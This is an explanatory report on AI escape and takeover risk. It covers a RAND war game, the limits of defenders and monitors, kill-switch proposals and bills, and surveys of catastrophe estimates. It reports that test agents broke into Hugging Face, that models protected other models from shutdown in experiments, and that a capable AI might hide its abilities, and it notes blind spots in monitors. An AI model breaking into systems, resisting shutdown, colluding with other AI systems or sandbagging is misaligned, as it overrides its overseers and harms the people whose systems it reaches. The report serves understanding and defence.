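The second turn took place a week later in the story. The players now learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. Many players thought that by this stage it might be almost impossible to respond effectively. They asked for several things that they thought the government lacked:

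- a way to shut down particular robots, vehicles and infrastructure, with the help of the companies that make them;
- experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model and trace its origin;
- secure communications, and backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care;
- a means of attacking a rogue AI;
- a channel for discussing such an emergency with China, opened before it happened.

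They also wanted a detailed plan. In two of the runs they discussed what to tell the public but could not agree. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the country's recovery.

RAND wrote the attack into the story, so the exercise is no evidence that an AI could carry it out. It is more useful for understanding the confusion of the first few days. The game was easier than a real crisis in one respect, because the organisers eventually told the players who was responsible. Real officials might have to decide whether to confront China before anyone knew for certain, and a mistaken confrontation between nuclear powers could kill far more people than the original attack.

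The players did find some steps that made sense no matter who was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

### What favours the defenders

People start out physically controlling nearly everything an AI needs. They own the chips, work in the power stations and can enter the data centers. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so a few governments and companies could do a lot to stop an escaped AI if they acted together.

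An escaped model would also have much less computing power than the defenders. A leading model is too large for a home computer, and Vermeer points out that a rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered devices while the defenders had whole data centres. If it held 1 per cent of the world's AI hardware and the defenders could use 20 per cent, they could run 20 times as many instances of a similar model. This would help greatly with searching for copies and repairing software. It might help less with protection, because an attacker needs only one unguarded system.

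The advantage could also shrink. As models need less computing power to run, a smaller site will be enough for the same level of ability. The defenders' models will improve too, but a model that was dangerous when it escaped may stay dangerous to a company that has not updated its equipment.

How much defenders can rely on AI is uncertain. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running ten trials of each, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time, and never caught 20 of them. If every attack had simply had a 50 per cent chance of detection in each trial, the chance of missing one ten times in a row would have been

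0.5¹⁰ = 0.001

so even one such attack among the 40 would have been a surprise. The monitor evidently had blind spots, and running the same monitor more often would not remove them. A different monitor might. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. Defenders would need to know that their AI was on their side as well, since models have protected other models from shutdown in experiments.

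Resilient infrastructure helps even when nobody can find the AI. If a water company's staff can work the valves by hand and have clean copies of its software, they can disconnect the company's computers for a week while investigators search them. A hospital with paper records and a store of drugs can manage without its ordering system for a while, so a developer has less reason to hesitate before shutting down the model that runs that system.

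These preparations don't depend on knowing who the attacker is. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, argues that defences able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also work if a criminal, a hostile state or an AI company were directing it. Such defences would be very hard to build, but more modest improvements would also help against ordinary hackers and storms.

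Several RAND researchers want governments to give this work higher priority. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI development takes. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience as a core part of competing in AI. A company may still see little profit in training staff to do by hand what its software does every day, because it pays for the training while its customers and neighbours get most of the benefit in a crisis.

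### What was ready by late 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI changed how it responds to alarms. An AI monitor now reads the reasoning that agents write down and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Axios reports that staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, though agents work fast enough to do a lot in that time. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An alarm is easier to design for a past incident than for the next one, but requiring a pause when staff are unsure is an improvement. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

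Businesses can also buy an off switch for their AI agents. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt anything from a single request to a company's entire account, and blocks the passwords an agent needs. It would do little against a copy of an AI running on a stranger's computers. To deal with such copies, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid licence, so that authorities could disable them without having to locate them. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to make them much harder to tamper with, and the countries with access to such chips would have to agree to use the technology.

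Senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also been practising for the public and political anger that might follow a disaster, most likely a cyberattack that knocked out a service such as banking or the internet, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which cites Axios. This planning is sensible for a company, but it does not help anyone find or stop an escaped AI.

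The US government had no law made for the purpose. President Trump has said that people will "always have something to stop them", meaning robots. The main proposal in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes its main terms:

- It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and operators that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering such a system to others.
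- Those operators must keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, and report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.
- Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown, but must first consult intelligence officials and the Commerce Department.
- Fines can run to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million if an operator ignores an emergency order.

At the end of November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January. It might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which took place two weeks before he introduced it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The agents in the break-in were being tested, and most ran on an unreleased model. The bill's reporting deadline is also long, given that the Hugging Face episode took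 less than 15 days from break-in to discovery. Moran has introduced a separate bill with a seven-day deadline, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026).

Both bills would give officials new information or authority. Colgan and colleagues think that current proposals focus too much on who should decide to stop an AI and too little on how to carry out that decision. A shutdown order from Homeland Security would work quickly if the developer hosted every copy. If a copy were running elsewhere, officials would still have to find the building, reach its operator and deal with the backup generators. No American agency has yet shown that it can do this in hours.

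## How likely is this, and how bad could it be?

Estimates of how likely AI is to cause a disaster range from almost zero to near certainty, partly because people have different disasters in mind. An AI that escaped human control might disrupt one company for a week, or it might kill everyone. Many surveys combine several outcomes in a single question.

### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What it means | Could people recover? |
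|---|---|---|
| Contained incident | People stop the AI after limited damage | Yes |
| Catastrophe | A large share of humanity dies | Probably, though it might take generations |
| Lasting loss of power | People survive but can no longer steer their own future | No |
| Extinction | Everyone dies | No |

The break-in at Hugging Face was contained. Forecasters often define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Today that would mean over 800 million people, about ten times as many as died in the Second World War.

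A lasting loss of human power need not involve any deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it could happen gradually, while people grew richer, and would be permanent if they had no realistic way to regain control over decisions. They also warn against treating evidence for one outcome as evidence for a worse one. A financial collapse or a regional war would not wipe out a species that lives on every continent, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people would fail to adapt and survive.

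If AI took over, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, would expect about half of the people alive to die, and he guesses that the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. Someone who accepted that guess and thought a takeover 20 per cent likely would put the chance of extinction from a takeover at 5 per cent.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's studies of hijacked robots and last-resort countermeasures, also led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They considered only whether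 an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, and they excluded lesser catastrophes.

Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

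The team did consider disease a plausible threat. A single disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. But the team judged that someone could probably design a combination of diseases that killed nearly everyone it infected. The main obstacle would be the communities that cut themselves off when the outbreak began, because the AI would have to reach them too.

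Ordinary global warming would not be enough either, since people could move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. The team concluded that a large enough release of them, hidden from international monitors, could leave people nowhere to live.

The starting hypothesis therefore held up for nuclear weapons but looked doubtful for the other two threats. Vermeer thinks extinction would be very hard to bring about and could not happen by accident in any of these scenarios. An AI would need four things:

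- an objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that would do the killing, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people, because it would still have work to do after society collapsed.

Vermeer concludes that the attempt would fail without all four, and today's AI still depends on people. The first requirement also goes well beyond an AI trying to free itself, since an agent that resists shutdown to finish a task has no goal of killing anyone. Some people who fear extinction expect it as a side effect, in which an AI uses up land and energy for some other purpose until people can no longer survive. Vermeer's list leaves out that slower route, though an AI would still need to be self-sufficient to complete it.

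Vermeer does not think the risk justifies stopping AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic monitoring and investing in AI safety research.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that RAND should have asked whether an AI could seize power, which seldom requires killing everybody. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it needed to cause extinction, by any method.

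This reply makes Vermeer's list less reassuring, because an AI would not need all four abilities at once. It could take power with people's help and learn to do without them decades later. But the Observatory assumes that an AI could win control and keep it, which is the hardest part. Germany had an army to occupy the Netherlands, and an AI would need people or robots to do the same. Unlimited time also would not give it a reason to kill everyone.

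The Observatory also objected that RAND examined only three methods, when a superintelligence might think of others. That is true, but no study could meet this objection, because researchers cannot examine methods that no one has thought of.

### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to turn the whole argument into a number, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He broke the danger into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true. In simplified form, they were:

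| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build capable AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

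Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.05

or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The method works only if each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true. Suppose someone thinks humanity has a 10 per cent chance of losing power to AI, all things considered, and puts that figure in the fifth row. The answer drops to 1.3 per cent only because the person has counted the same doubts twice. Yudkowsky makes a more general complaint about what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any event will look unlikely if a writer splits it into enough steps and hesitates to call any of them nearly certain. For example, ten steps at 80 per cent each give an overall probability of 11 per cent.

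A chain of estimates can also make the danger look too large. Few people like to write down 1 per cent for a step they can imagine happening. If the right figure is 1 per cent and someone writes 20, the final answer is 20 times too high. Leaving out a necessary step also makes the answer too high.

Small changes to the inputs also matter. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five figures by ten percentage points brings the final estimate to 12 per cent, and lowering them by ten brings it to less than 2. Sienicki and Sienicki reject the idea that one multiplication can cover every case, because misuse, accidents and competition between companies can lead to disaster by different routes. Carlsmith's chain covers only one of those routes. It is more useful for finding which step two people disagree about than for producing a reliable figure.

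### What people answer when someone asks

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart) describes the largest of the well-known surveys, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

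In the same survey, AI Impacts asked another group how likely it was that people would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would lead to the same outcome. Their median was 10 per cent, higher than the first group's, even though failing to control AI is only one of the ways it could cause extinction. Either the two groups happened to differ, or mentioning control made the danger easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues found that, depending on the wording, 38 to 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

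In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put it at 0.38 per cent. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent estimates from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. They estimated the risk of a catastrophe, meaning that AI directly causes the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The survey asked them to imagine two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's later post, *Automating Catastrophic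 Risk Forecasts* (2026), also gives the experts' overall estimates.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Overall | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median expert's figures. Even a 2 per cent chance of losing at least 800 million people means an expected loss of at least 16 million lives.

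The panel thought smaller disasters much more likely than a global catastrophe, which experts considered unlikely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 70 per cent for superforecasters and 35 per cent for the public. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

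AI models now make such forecasts too. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models for an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47 per cent by 2030, 6 per cent by 2050 and 12.3 per cent by 2100. One model had matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark in July. That is a good reason to take models' forecasts seriously on questions with answers known within months or a few years, but nobody has scored a forecast for 2100.

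Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median estimate was 10 per cent, and 88 per cent of their answers named loss of control as the most likely cause. Estimates rose with the price of the model, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Kauk does not treat the answers as independent judgements, because the models had probably learned from people's published estimates, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

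### Who was asked, and how

Some groups gave much higher figures than the 2023 researchers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities answered a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not only AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of people who attended an event at Harvard on existential risk from AI.

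| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power from AI | 5% | Middle 90%: 0 to 70% |
| Tournament forecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% for experts, 0.38% for superforecasters | Middle 90%: about one in a million to 37%, leaving out answers of zero |
| 59 leaders in the field, 2026 | Extinction or loss of power from any cause by 2100 | 25% | 5 to 95% |
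| Harvard audience | Extinction or similar loss of power from AI | 40 to 60% | Mean: 50.5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Same question as the 2023 researchers | 10% | Middle 90%: 3.5 to 15.8% |

People who go to an evening event about AI and extinction are more likely than others to worry about the danger, and people who work on it for a living have usually already decided that it is serious. They may be right, but their median cannot represent the opinion of AI researchers in general. Even the 2023 survey may overrepresent people with strong views, since most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply.

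The wording of a question can affect estimates more than expertise does. The public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 per cent to one in 15 million when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Figures also change meaning as people repeat them. The Forecasting Research Institute says Amodei put the chance of human extinction at 25 per cent, but he gave that figure for the chance of things going "really, really badly".

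The word "catastrophic" causes similar trouble. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts judged each of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 5 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance within five years. The forecasting panel's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.3 per cent. The two groups were almost certainly imagining disasters of very different sizes, since the 24 risks include discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, which can ruin many lives without killing a tenth of humanity.

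An estimate may also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Someone could fully agree with them and still think a catastrophe by 2030 is unlikely, because they doubt that anyone will build such an AI by then.

In the newest survey of AI researchers, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The survey was about policy, so it doesn't show how likely they think a disaster is. One person might want to slow down over a 2 per cent risk of extinction, while another might accept a 10 per cent risk for the sake of new medicines.

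### What the events of 2026 changed

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged the evidence about loss of control to be unusually ambiguous. Much of it at the time came from theory and from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The incidents that summer showed that agents will sometimes break into real systems. The stop-order tests published in the autumn were more reassuring. None of this shows whether a much more capable AI would try to take power permanently, or could keep that power if it did.

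How far the incidents should move an estimate depends on how surprising they would have been if the danger were small. Suppose someone starts at 5 per cent. They think an incident like the one at Hugging Face was 90 per cent likely by now if AI is heading for catastrophe, and 60 per cent likely if it is not, since careless testing could cause one anyway. Their new estimate should be

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.07

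or about 7 per cent. A person who had been sure that agents would never do such a thing outside a contrived test should change their mind much more.

The expert panel answered weeks before the break-in became public, and the AI models made their higher forecasts afterwards. The gap does not measure the effect of the incident, because the experts and the models also have different forecasting habits.

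### The case that society sets the pace

Sceptics can accept that AI is powerful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that society will change only as fast as people and organisations do.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials take years, because regulators require them and untested drugs can hurt people. This is a reason to doubt the common expectation that a superintelligence would quickly cure nearly every disease. Kapoor and colleagues would still ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe, and they criticise people who use such obstacles as a reason to keep everything as it is.

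In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed the world over many years of investment and reorganisation. Factory owners, for instance, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own.

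They also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI can harm the world only through the access it has, and people usually give a system important work after it has proved itself on less important work. A system that misread its instructions badly enough to threaten humanity would probably have failed at something smaller first, and its owners would have lost money on it and fixed or dropped it. In the meantime, the owners could limit what it could reach, keep records of what it did and build in ways to stop it.

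Kapoor and colleagues think many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. That assumption leads the executives to promise a century of progress in a few years, and the critics to want above all to slow the technology down. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever any one company does, so they want many defences, of which making AI systems behave well is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected and most important defence.

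They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress depend on. But they see a growing gap between how AI does on open-ended work and on tasks with answers a computer can check, and most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use the second kind. In their own first tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the research papers that agents wrote.

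### The reply from people who expect AI to automate research

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of AI's abilities growing faster than people can understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing this research, because no company or country wants to slow down alone.

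The signatories did not say that runaway progress was certain or give a probability, but their concern points to a weakness in the argument from slow adoption. AI research happens on computers inside companies that are eager to automate it and don't have to protect patients or wait for a regulator. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the resulting worry as a surge in AI's abilities, followed by a range of risks to humanity. In such a surge, a far stronger AI could appear while hospitals and governments were still adapting to last year's.

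Slow adoption is also less of an obstacle to an AI that breaks into systems. A hospital can take ten years to approve an AI system, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need approval. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger on how fast AI will transform medicine than on whether it could escape and do damage online. The argument is stronger again where an AI would need its own factories, robots and power stations, because these take time to build.

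The rejected papers are good evidence that agents could not yet replace research scientists, but weaker evidence about the next few years. The tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests have grown much longer since March 2025, though most of these also have checkable answers. AI could also speed up research a good deal by doing the checkable parts while people did the rest.

### What the disagreement is about

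The expected speed of AI progress explains much of the difference between estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow. Two people who disagreed only about what AI will be able to do in 2030 could therefore give estimates of 2 and 10 per cent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why a middle ground between their view and the AI 2027 scenario is hard to find. The two sides disagree about how technology changes society, as well as about dates.

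We also don't yet know whether skill at checkable tasks will carry over to open-ended ones. If it does, AI could soon do most AI research. Otherwise, people will still limit the pace of research and have more time to notice problems.

It is also unclear whether training will keep agents obedient as they become more capable. The stop-order tests are encouraging, but the agents in them had no long-term goals of their own, and people were watching for resistance.

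Forecasters also disagree about whether warnings would prompt governments to act in time. Some on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to do so before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Warnings help less if AI advances so fast that the next system arrives before new rules do, or if a capable AI hides its abilities.

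For an earlier study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger, to see whether discussion could settle the matter. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other.

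The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to narrow their gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. They were much closer about the next thousand years. The chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time was 30 per cent according to the sceptics and 40 per cent according to the concerned group.
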